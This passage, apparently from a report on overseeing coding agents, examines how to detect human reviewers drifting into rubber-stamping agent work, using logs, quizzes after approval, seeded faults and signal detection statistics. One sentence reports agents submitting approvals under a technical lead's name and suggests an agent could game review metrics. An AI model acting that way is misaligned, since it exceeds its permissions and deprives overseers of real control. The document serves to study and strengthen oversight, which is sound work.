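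Because people can read only so fast, the largest share of the code that reviewers could have read shrinks if changes keep growing and review time doesn't. But the extra lines could be repetitive code that needs little attention, or the reviewers could have become faster with practice. A fall in review time is a good reason to look more closely at a sample of those reviews, but it doesn't prove that they were poor.

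### Opened diffs and time on screen

A developer who approves a change without opening its diff anywhere hasn't reviewed the diff. A log from one review tool can't establish this, because the developer may have read the changes in a code editor or on the command line. If the tool displays the diff automatically, a record that it was opened is even weaker evidence that the developer read it.

Developers can also open a diff without reading all of it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 56% of developers said they inspected diffs when reviewing an agent's code, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount agents produce. So many of those who open a diff probably read only parts of it. Developers who inspect diffs more often also seem to review some agent actions more closely, but all these answers are self-reported, and nobody checked them against logs.

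A more detailed log records which files are on screen and for how long. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) used such a log in an experiment with 106 developers. Each developer reviewed a change to five short Java files, and the researchers had planted a different fault in each of two files without telling them. One faulty file came first and the other last, and the researchers swapped the two for about half the developers.

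The time that developers had the file on screen differed between the first and last positions, but the effect of position on finding faults depended on the fault:

- One file calculated discounts. Its documentation promised 10% off for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. When this file came last, developers had 64% lower odds of finding the fault. If half of them would have found it in the first file, that means about 26% would have found it in the last.
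- The other file calculated shipping costs. A missing instruction made the program charge British customers twice what it should have. Developers were about as likely to find this fault in either position.

Time on screen therefore seems to be a poor general measure of how well someone has reviewed a file. A reader may spot some faults at a glance but must compare the code with its documentation to find others. The experiment didn't vary viewing time independently of position, so it can't show how much an extra minute on a file helps. It also measured whether people found faults rather than how well they understood the code.

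### Scroll depth

Scroll depth is the share of a document above the lowest point that has appeared on screen. Software can calculate it from three numbers:

scroll depth = (furthest distance scrolled + height of the screen) / height of the document.

With a 600-line diff and a screen that fits 50 lines, scroll depth is already 8% when the diff opens. If the developer then jumps to the end, it becomes 100%, although only the first and last 50 lines have been on screen for more than a moment. A diff that fits on the screen has a scroll depth of 100% without any scrolling.

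Low scroll depth is more informative than high scroll depth. If it never passes 40% on a 600-line diff, the bottom 360 lines never appeared in the diff window, so the developer can't have read them there. This holds only if the software handles folded sections correctly, because folding a long file shortens the document.

*Attention Span For Personalisation* (2016) uses scroll depth to estimate people's interest in web pages. It assumes, without testing this, that someone who scrolls through 100% of a news article has probably read it all. *ScrollTest* (2022) describes earlier research in which readers preferred to skip large blocks of text and then scroll back. Readers also differed in whether they liked to read at the top, middle or bottom of the screen, so even a log of every visible line wouldn't show which line someone was reading.

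Nobody appears to have directly tested whether scroll depth or opening a diff predicts how well people understand code. The closest study of scrolling used news articles. In *Predicting Text Readability from Scrolling Interactions* (2021), Gooding, Mak and colleagues asked people in the United States and India to read one easy and one difficult article and answer three comprehension questions on each. Software recorded their position in the text every tenth of a second while they scrolled.

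| Measure, adjusted for the article's length | Correlation with comprehension, easy articles | Correlation with comprehension, difficult articles |
|---|---|---|
| Average scrolling speed | −0.35 | −0.26 |
| Reading time | 0.10 | 0.14 |

People who scrolled more slowly tended to understand more, and scrolling speed predicted understanding better than total reading time did. But the correlation was −0.35, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores, so many slow scrollers must have scored badly and many fast ones well.

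The researchers used scroll depth to decide whom to include, so the study doesn't show how useful that measure is. They dropped people who never scrolled or didn't get halfway through an article, which left 518 of 600. This sensibly removed people who plainly hadn't read the text, but it meant the analysis couldn't compare them with everyone else. Code also differs from news, because a reviewer may need to jump between a function and the places that use it. Someone tracing a fault this way might scroll fast and understand a great deal.

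The closest study of agent-written code, by Balepur and colleagues, compared students who accepted edits file by file with students who had them accepted automatically. It didn't record how much of each diff the students read.

### Comments

A review comment can reveal more about a reviewer's understanding than the time they took to approve the change. Suppose a coding agent adds a lock that closes an account after repeated failed logins, and the reviewer comments that a successful login should reset the count of failed attempts. If the reviewer wrote this unaided, they understood at least that part of the change. Counting comments loses this information, because a remark about spacing counts as much as one about how the lock works.

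Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects and found that files shown earlier received more comments than files shown later. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) reports the same pattern, but more than 57% of the files in the earlier positions appeared in later bug fixes. Files that received comments evidently still had bugs, but this doesn't show that the comments were useless, since complicated files may both prompt more discussion and contain more bugs.

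The number of comments on each file also depends on the size of the change. In *Does Order Matter?*, each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of a comment on any given file by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. If agents start submitting larger pull requests, comments per file could fall sharply even if each reviewer works as hard as before. Files without comments might then be getting less attention, but this would be because the change is larger, not because reviewers have grown indifferent to the agent's work.

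### Pauses, eye movements and heart rate

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded much more than a normal review tool would. While 36 participants worked with a coding agent, the researchers logged their typing and cursor movements, tracked their eyes with smart glasses, and measured their heart rate and breathing with a watch. This let them compare these signals with whether each participant had fixed the silent defects.

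Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it, which was the clearest difference between the two. They also spent more of that time without typing when they fixed the defect (62.2%) than when they missed it (42.5%). Their typing speed, how often they deleted text and how far they moved the cursor did not clearly differ.

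People who find a fault may take longer because finding it creates more work, so their longer times don't show that checking for longer finds more faults. Suppose everyone spends 5.8 minutes getting the function written and checking it, and those who noticed the fault then spend another five minutes confirming it, getting the code corrected and testing the new version. The averages would exactly match those in the study, even though the successful participants had checked for no longer than anyone else.

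The pauses could have the same cause. Going by the averages, people spent roughly 6.7 minutes without typing when they fixed the defect and 2.5 minutes when they missed it. The rest of their time differed by less than a minute. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people may have been reading the code, returning to the requirements or thinking about unusual cases. Some may also have been waiting for the agent to fix the defect. To find out whether longer checking helps people find faults, researchers would need to measure only the time before each person first noticed something wrong.

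Eye movements were less reliable. A fixation is a moment when the eyes rest on one spot. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants made about 147 fixations a minute when they fixed the defect and 167 when they missed it. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another averaged 7.4 more fixations a minute on the task where they succeeded. For this group, treating frequent fixations as a sign of carelessness would have been wrong on average.

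The heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish good code from faulty code, or fixed defects from missed ones. They mostly showed people becoming calmer as the session went on. The glasses also measured pulse, but the readings were too noisy to use. Averaging over a whole task could have hidden a brief reaction when someone spotted a fault, so better measurements might still detect one.

Participants rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they had spent longer than they usually did, and on tasks where they had run the code more often than usual. But people who generally worked longer than others didn't rate themselves as more thorough overall. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore doubt that a single threshold would suit everyone. For example, a two-minute minimum for reviews could repeatedly flag a fast expert but miss a slow reader who had stopped paying attention.

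A personal baseline has its own problems for detecting supervision drift. Developers get faster as they learn a system, so a fall from four minutes per review to two could mean growing skill or declining care. And if a developer was already approving passively when measurement began, their later reviews would look normal.

### Longer looks at code labeled as AI-written

In their eye-tracking study, Khojah and colleagues tested whether people review code differently when they believe AI wrote it. Each participant reviewed four files averaging 77 lines. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as AI-generated and varied which participants saw the labels, so they could compare how people looked at the same code with and without a label.

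Participants looked at the complicated six-line passage for about five seconds longer (a third more) when it was labeled, and at the 25-line passage for about 15 seconds longer (60% more). The length of their saccades didn't change. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of detailed, line-by-line reading, so they conclude that people spent more time on the code without examining it more thoroughly.

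Salerno and colleagues cite the study as evidence of a gap between how reviewers say they work and what they do. Many participants said they had reviewed the labeled code more thoroughly, but their saccades didn't confirm this. Others said the label made no difference to their approach, yet tended to give the labeled passages extra attention.

However, saccade length may miss some kinds of careful checking. The labels included the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some looked back and forth between the instruction and the code to check that they matched, which takes extra time but doesn't necessarily shorten eye movements within the code.

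The study doesn't show whether the extra time was useful. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't score whether participants found them, and told participants they wouldn't be assessed. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs, but as with the silent defects, some of that time may have come after the person noticed the problem.

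### When a measure becomes a target

Some organizations use these measures to manage reviews, or plan to. Meta (2022) wanted faster code reviews but worried that pushing for speed would encourage rubber-stamping, so it also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a diff. It expected this to fall if reviewers began approving without proper review.

Pairing the two measures makes sense, because a company that cut reading time would probably notice. But Meta doesn't report testing Eyeball Time against the faults reviewers missed. It also introduced a feature that offers reviewers another diff as soon as they finish one. Review actions per day rose by 17%, which Meta presents as a success without saying what happened to Eyeball Time.

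Similar measures may become evidence for regulators or auditors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that a firm claiming human approval of its agents' actions should support the claim with the time people take to approve, how often they edit or reject proposals, and other evidence. The aim is reasonable, since an agent whose actions are approved as a formality has more autonomy than the firm's policy states. The paper also proposes checking the quality of a sample of reviews and running tests with seeded faults. These checks are useful because a firm that supplied only the times and rates could satisfy an auditor even if nobody had read the agents' proposals.

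Developers who know they are being measured can change the numbers without reviewing more carefully. They can leave a diff open while answering email, scroll to the bottom without reading, or reject the occasional harmless request. An agent with access to a developer's account could do some of this too, much as agents at Bashi AI submitted approvals under the technical lead's name. Honest developers may also waste time on trivial changes to avoid looking careless.

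A small writing experiment shows that activity can rise without much change in the result. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked 21 people to write opinion pieces with help from a chatbot and warned 12 of them that software would scan their work for AI-written text. The warned writers took a median of 668 seconds per piece, against 560 for the others, and exchanged slightly more messages with the chatbot. Both groups still copied its text heavily, with median overlap scores of 0.953 and 0.978, where 1 is an exact copy.

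The groups were too small to show that the warning caused the extra activity. The writing may also have changed, because readers who had to pick the human-written piece from each pair chose the warned writer's 54% of the time. But someone judging the writers by time and messages alone would have greatly overestimated how much of the text was the writers' own.

Forcing people to wait doesn't guarantee that they read either. In Tabach's experiment, readers had to wait ten seconds before answering. A quarter of the answers came within 10.6 seconds, and their accuracy was close to chance. In about three quarters of all cases, people decided from a 150-word preview without opening either full text. A minimum viewing time on an approval screen would similarly remove very short times from the log, and those are the only very informative ones.

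### The cost to developers' privacy

Measuring review behavior also means monitoring people at work. A record that someone opened a diff reveals fairly little about them, but continuous logs of typing, eye movements and heart rate could reveal when they take breaks, how tired they are and perhaps something about their health. On the available evidence, companies have little reason to collect eye-movement or heart-rate data, since neither reliably showed who had caught a fault.

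Judging developers by detailed logs can also be unfair. A blind developer who uses a screen reader may hardly scroll, and someone with dyslexia may read more slowly than their colleagues. Comparing each person with their own past behavior would avoid some of this unfairness, but the company would have to keep a long record of each person, which makes the surveillance worse.

A company could limit the harm by using the data to improve its tools instead of ranking its staff. If a team often approves 600-line diffs in 20 seconds, the company could ask the agent for smaller changes or give reviewers more time, without needing to know who approved which diff. Developers would also have less reason to game the data, because they would gain nothing by leaving a window open.

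## How to measure supervision drift with direct tests

A team can test reviewers directly by questioning them about a change just after they approve it and by occasionally showing them a request they should refuse. These tests check what the reviewer understood and whether the request deserved approval, which approval times and scroll depth don't measure. If the team repeats the tests for months at the same level of difficulty, it can find out whether supervision is getting worse.

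Nobody appears to have published a study that uses direct tests to measure supervision drift with coding agents. The design below draws on research on code comprehension, baggage screening and mammography, so parts of it may need changing once someone tries it.

### Asking what the code will do

Suppose a reviewer has just approved the change that locks an account after five failed login attempts. Before acting on the approval, the software hides the diff and asks the reviewer whether the code will lock the account if a customer enters four wrong passwords, then the right one, then another wrong one.

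The account stays open if a successful login resets the count, but the fifth wrong password locks it if the agent left out the reset. The team can run the code to get the correct answer instead of trusting the agent's description. The reviewer then says what the code should do in the same case. A reviewer who expects the code to lock the account but thinks it should stay open has found the fault, but one who expects it to stay open when the code would lock it has approved code they misread.

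The same approach works for commands. After a developer approves `./build.sh`, a tester could ask which folders it will change, then check the answer by running the script in an isolated copy of the project.

The questions should come after the decision, because an earlier question can prompt people to read something they would have skipped. The questions should also come before the software carries out the action, so that the reviewer can still withdraw approval.

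Hiding the diff makes the quiz partly a memory test, so the software can show the diff again after the first answer and let the reviewer try once more. If the second answer is much better, the reviewer can follow the code but probably hadn't read it closely. If both answers are wrong, the reviewer probably doesn't understand the code. More time with the diff would help only in the first case.

### Choosing the questions

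Some questions about code are easy to answer without understanding it. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, compared several common types of question. Five professional engineers ranked eight short Java methods from easiest to hardest to understand, discussing their disagreements over three rounds. Then 44 students read the same methods and answered questions about them. The researchers checked which of the students' results matched the engineers' ranking.

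| What the researchers measured | Correlation with the experts' ranking |
|---|---|
| Time to predict the output for a given input | 0.86 |
| Time to write a summary of what the code does | 0.71 |
| Students' ratings of how hard the code was | 0.50 |
| Time spent reading before the questions | 0.50 |
| Time to answer a question about syntax | −0.21 |
| Correct answers to a question about syntax | −0.37 |

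For the output question, students had to work out what a method that checks whether project names are valid would return for the name "al_". The syntax question was whether the code used a certain variable in a condition, which students could answer by searching for the variable's name. An approval quiz should therefore use questions about what the code will output.

The study measured the difficulty of the code rather than any one person's understanding of it. A method that takes most students a long time is probably difficult, but a single reviewer who takes a long time may be slow, careful or distracted, so it makes more sense to score individual reviewers on whether their predictions are right. The students also got faster during the session without becoming less accurate, so a team shouldn't take faster quiz answers as a sign of declining care.

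Guessing can inflate the scores. On five yes-or-no questions, someone who guesses will get at least four right 19% of the time. With four options per question, this falls to less than 2%.

### Scoring explanations

A person's explanation can reveal gaps in understanding that a few set questions miss. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 16 people each use two versions of a spreadsheet agent. One made all its changes and then summarized them. The other paused at each step, showed the formula it was using and let the person ask questions or make corrections.

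After each task, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted the parts of each explanation that described a step, explained why a change happened, mentioned a formula, pointed out an error or named a particular cell, column or value. Explanations averaged 4.38 such parts with the step-by-step version and 2.94 with the other version. But participants completed about half of the required subtasks with either version, so comparing the finished spreadsheets wouldn't have revealed the difference in their explanations.

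A count like this rewards people for saying more, whether or not they are right. The step-by-step agent also gave people explanations they could repeat. For approvals, it would be better to list in advance what a good explanation must contain, such as the reset after a successful login, and to subtract points for false statements. Scorers shouldn't know whether an answer came from early or late in the study, because they might expect later ones to be worse.

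### Quizzes that developers already use

A few developers already quiz themselves. *Understanding is the new bottleneck* (Litt, 2026) describes having an agent write an explanation of each change, followed by five questions. Litt doesn't send code to colleagues before passing the quiz, and follows the same rule when reviewing theirs. Litt calls the quiz a "speed regulator" because it keeps the work from moving faster than the person's understanding.

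This is one developer's account, and the quiz is a learning aid, not a measurement. If the agent has misunderstood its own change, the explanation and the answer key may contain the same mistake. A codebase's test suite is a more independent source of questions. In Mergify's *New hire on a codebase I didn’t write*, an engineer describes a tool that provides one question a day based on the company's test suite. The engineer was adding code to the system almost every day but got only three of the first ten questions right.

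### How a quiz changes the review

People who know a quiz is coming are likely to read more carefully, which is why Litt uses one. But quizzing developers after every approval is a poor way to observe ordinary reviewing, because it measures how well they understand code when they expect to be tested.

The team can reduce this effect by quizzing a small, random share of approvals. It should tell developers that quizzes will happen but not when. To measure the effect that remains, it can randomly assign some developers to be quizzed on one in 10 approvals and others on one in 100, then compare how many faults each group catches. If the frequently quizzed group catches many more, its quiz scores overstate how well people normally review.

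A quiz also can't show whether someone would have refused a bad request. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, a few people knew the code was faulty and still failed to fix it. A test of that decision has to include requests that should be refused.

### Planting faults safely

A seeded fault is a known, harmless test case placed among real approval requests. For a permission prompt, the software can display a dangerous command and run nothing if the developer approves it. For a pull request, the team can put the fault in a copy that the software will never merge.

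The faults should resemble mistakes that agents actually make, and someone other than the reviewers should confirm that each one is serious enough to refuse. Otherwise a reviewer might approve an item for a good reason and the team would count it as a miss. The agent shouldn't have access to the list of planted faults, since it might mention one in its summary.

The team also needs to measure how often reviewers refuse acceptable requests, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted fault. The team can use requests from ordinary work, which include plenty of acceptable ones. Some refusals will be justified, so a second person has to check the refused requests, but there are usually few enough to make this manageable.

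### Separating discrimination from willingness to approve

These tests produce two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of unacceptable items the reviewer refuses, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of acceptable items they refuse. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analyzing yes-or-no decisions, combines them into two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, −0.95 for 17% and −1.64 for 5%. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the reviewer tells bad items from good ones, with 0 meaning no better than chance. The criterion, c, measures how much suspicion the reviewer needs before refusing, so a higher value means they approve more readily.

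The fall from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused could mean two different things, depending on their false alarm rates, which are invented here:

| Situation | Hit rate | False alarm rate (invented) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Late, if false alarms stay the same | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Late, if false alarms fall sharply | 5% | 0.4% | 1.01 | 2.15 |

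If false alarms stay at 3%, the late reviewers refuse dangerous commands hardly more often than harmless ones. This is supervision drift, because they have lost most of their ability to tell the two apart. The value of c also rises, because it depends partly on the hit rate, so a rise in c doesn't by itself mean that only the threshold has moved.

If false alarms fall to 0.4%, d′ is about the same as before. The reviewers can still tell good commands from bad ones but have become more willing to approve both. Among 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, a reviewer would let through about 1.2 more dangerous ones on average and wrongly refuse about 26 fewer harmless ones. The change is worthwhile only if letting through one dangerous command does less harm than about 21 needless refusals, which is clearly not the case for a command that deletes a customer database.

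*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a similar result from an experiment in which people searched images for targets. When half the images contained targets, people found 58% of them and had a false alarm rate of 2%. When a tenth of the images did, people found 40% and had a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Calculated from these averages, d′ hardly changed, at 2.26 and 2.40, but c rose from 0.93 to 1.45.

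### Passive approval can look like a higher threshold

d′ and c can mislead when a reviewer approves some requests without reading them. Suppose someone judges 29% of requests as well as ever and approves the other 71% unread. Their hit rate falls from 17% to 5%, and their false alarm rate falls in the same proportion, from 3% to 0.88%. That gives a d′ of 0.73 and a c of 2.01, which looks much more like a raised threshold than a loss of discrimination.

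Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. The same could easily happen to people reviewing a coding agent's requests at work. Comprehension questions can help distinguish a reviewer who read a request and decided it was safe enough from one who approved it without looking. The first should be able to say what the request does, but the second usually can't.

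There is also a technical problem with d′. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, instructed 31 airport security officers to change how readily they treated a bag as suspicious. When the officers became readier to do so, d′ fell, even though the instructions hadn't changed what the officers could recognize. The researchers favor a related measure:

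d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

The suggested value of s for baggage screening is 0.6. If that value also held for permission prompts, a reviewer whose ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones had not changed would catch about 8% of dangerous commands at a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Catching 5% would then indicate a slight decline in that ability. The right value for permission prompts is unknown, but a team could estimate it by having reviewers rate how suspicious each request seems, which shows how they would perform at several thresholds.

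### How many seeded faults it takes

A handful of tests can't show whether one person has changed. If someone catches one planted fault in January and none in June, chance is a perfectly good explanation. The number of seeded faults needed in each period is roughly

n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates and m is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five.

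For a fall from 17% to 5%, n is about 105 tests per period. If a developer answers 50 prompts a day and one in 100 is a test, collecting that many would take 210 working days for the first period alone. Making one prompt in 20 a test would cut this to 42 days, but then at least 5% of the developer's prompts would be dangerous, which is probably far more than usual.

Large drops from a high starting hit rate are easier to detect. Detecting a drop in a reviewer's hit rate from 80% to 40% takes about 23 tests per period, while a drop from 80% to 60% takes about 82.

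Very small samples also make d′ misleading. The formula fails when the hit rate is 0 or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common fix replaces a hit rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of tests. With a false alarm rate of 3%, a reviewer who catches none of five faults gets an adjusted hit rate of 10% and a d′ of 0.60, while one who catches none of 20 gets a d′ of −0.08. Both reviewers missed every fault, so the difference comes entirely from the adjustment.

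Estimating false alarm rates also requires long records. At a rate of 0.4%, a reviewer wrongly refuses only about four of every 1,000 harmless requests, so a couple more or fewer refusals would noticeably change d′.

For most companies, it is therefore more realistic to measure drift across a team than in each developer. Twenty-one developers who each review five seeded faults per period would provide 105 tests. If some developers decline much more than others, the team will need more tests, and the results still won't show who declined. The advantage is that managers couldn't use them to rank individuals.

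Medical researchers have faced the same problem. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a clinic's normal workload. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the specialists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic, where cancer was rare. They missed 12% of the same cancers in a separate session where half of the cases had cancer.

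### Why rare faults are easier to miss

The gap between the clinic and the separate session is an example of the low-prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) first demonstrated the effect. Participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, and roughly four times that percentage when targets appeared in 1%. In the 1% condition, each participant had to complete 2,000 searches to encounter 20 targets.

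*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to recognize targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

All these experiments involved looking for something in an image. Reasoning about a login counter is a different task, and nobody seems to have varied the rarity of faults in an agent's work to see how reviewers respond. But if the effect carries over, a better agent could make reviewers more likely to approve its remaining mistakes, simply because they are rarer.

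The rate of seeded faults needs to stay constant from one test to the next. If it rises from 1% of requests in spring to 5% in autumn, reviewers may catch a larger share of the faults without having become more skilled.

### What airports learned from projected threats

Many airports already use seeded faults. Their X-ray machines sometimes add an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, a practice called threat image projection. An officer who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Officers whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

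Projected threats also make officers see threats more often, but the rate at which airports insert these test images is secret for security reasons. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained officers, too, miss rare threats. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that officers in the same study did better on a set of bags with many threats, and that the improvement lasted when threats became rare again.

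Becker and colleagues tested how far such gains extend. In one experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T was present in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 test displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback, made the students better at finding Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

The researchers then had people look for both Ts and Os. When every test display contained a T, people got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that had appeared most often in tests, and didn't inspect more of the display overall.

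For coding agents, this suggests that if a team plants only deletion commands, its reviewers could learn to look for deletions. Their hit rate would rise, but they would still miss commands that read passwords. The planted faults should cover several types, and the team could hold one type back until the end of the study to check whether any improvement extends to it.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found a similar limit in 2005. When they mixed common and rare targets, people missed 11% of the most common kind and 52% of the rarest. Adding many easy, familiar faults may therefore do little to help reviewers catch the unusual ones that worry developers most.

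The tests also have to look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that some projected images look artificial or show implausible situations. Developers might likewise learn to recognize a planted command because it names a folder that doesn't exist in their project, and they would then score well by spotting tests.

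Deciding when to give feedback is harder. If developers never learn the results, they can't improve and may resent the tests. But Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback after every decision, perhaps because it kept confirming that nothing was there. For measurement, the better compromise is probably to report results at the end of each period. Developers who refuse a planted command still need to know right away that it was a test, or they will waste time investigating it.

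Being watched can also change the results. According to Becker and colleagues, filming people as they searched improved their detection overall, though rare targets remained harder to find. Carnegie Mellon University describes a simulated video surveillance task in which people missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, and 25% when there were 25. A heavily tested team's hit rate is therefore weak evidence of how well an untested team would do. Airports partly avoid this problem by never stopping the tests, so the test conditions are also the normal working conditions.

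A team that mainly wants to catch more faults may have other options, such as adding a second reviewer. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases raised detection no more than having two people read each image.

### Telling drift from a better agent

If π is the share of requests that are unacceptable, then

approval rate = π(1 − H) + (1 − π)(1 − F).

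Suppose 2% of requests are unacceptable. With the early figures from the example, the approval rate is 96.7%. If the reviewer loses most of their discrimination and false alarms stay at 3%, the rate rises only to 97.0%. If the reviewer instead becomes readier to approve, it rises to 99.5%. A manager watching the approval rate would therefore worry more about the reviewer who became readier to approve, even though losing discrimination is the more serious decline.

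Seeded faults are used to estimate H, and checked refusals of ordinary requests are used to estimate F. To estimate π, independent reviewers can examine a random sample of the agent's real requests without knowing which ones colleagues approved. If π falls and H and F stay the same, the agent has improved but supervision hasn't changed.

To follow reviewers over time, a team can fit a statistical model to their answers on the test items:

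logit P(approve) = reviewer + b × experience + g × date + k × difficulty

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of approval, ln(p / (1 − p)), which lets the effects add up without the probability going below 0 or above 100%. The terms on the right are:

- Reviewer: how inclined this person is to approve in general.
- Experience: how many of the agent's requests the person has reviewed, with b as the effect of each additional hundred.
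- Date: changes that affect everyone at once, such as a redesigned approval screen, with g as the effect per month.
- Difficulty: how hard it is to judge the item, with k as the effect. The team can estimate this beforehand from how long other people take to predict what the code will do, the measure that agreed best with Arvan and colleagues' experts.

The test items must stay the same, or at least equally difficult, throughout the study. Improvements in the agent then can't explain a rise in approvals of the same bad items, so the rise must come from the reviewers or their circumstances. Because developers may remember an item, the team can write several versions of each fault, such as a missing reset in a login counter and in a download limit, and vary which version each developer sees first.

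Suppose b is 0.68 for unacceptable items. After 200 more requests, a reviewer who initially approved 83% of dangerous commands would approve 95%. To interpret this, the team also needs b for acceptable items. If it is 0.68 as well, approvals of harmless commands would rise from 97% to 99.2%, and the reviewer would just be more willing to approve everything. If b is higher for unacceptable items than for acceptable ones, the reviewer is getting worse at telling them apart.

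The model can separate experience from date only if people start at different times. If everyone begins using the agent in January, experience and date increase together, much as they did in *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of pull-request reviewers. If half the team starts in June instead, newcomers and experienced reviewers can judge the same items in the same month. The team should choose at random who starts early, because otherwise enthusiasts might go first, and they might trust the agent more from the start.

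Fixed test items eventually become outdated. An agent that no longer forgets to reset counters may start making subtler mistakes, and reviewers could keep passing the old tests while missing the new mistakes. Each period's test should therefore combine the original items with some recent mistakes from the agent's real work. Only scores on the original items can be compared directly over time, but the recent items show whether reviewers who pass the original ones also catch the agent's current mistakes.

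### Reading the results together

In the table, "checking" means visible activity such as opening diffs and running tests, and "detection" means results on the fixed test items.

| Approval of ordinary requests | Checking | Detection | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Unchanged | Hits and false alarms unchanged | The agent has improved, if independent checks also find fewer bad requests |
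| Up or unchanged | Down | Hits and false alarms unchanged | Reviewers have become more efficient, or check in ways the software doesn't record |
| About the same | Unchanged or down | Hits down, false alarms unchanged | Supervision drift: reviewers are worse at telling bad requests from good ones |
| Up | Little change | Hits and false alarms down, quiz scores unchanged | Reviewers understand the requests but need more suspicion before they refuse |
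| Up | Down | Hits, false alarms and quiz scores down | Supervision drift through more passive approval |
| About the same | Up | Hits unchanged or down | Reviewers are busier but their checks are badly aimed, or they are trying to look thorough |
| Down | Up | Hits and false alarms up | Reviewers are more suspicious, and d′ shows whether they are also more accurate |
| Any | Any | Hits low from the start and unchanged | Oversight was already poor, so this is not drift |
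| Any | Any | Hits unchanged on old items but down on the agent's recent mistakes | The old tests no longer represent the agent's faults, or reviewers have learned to recognize them |
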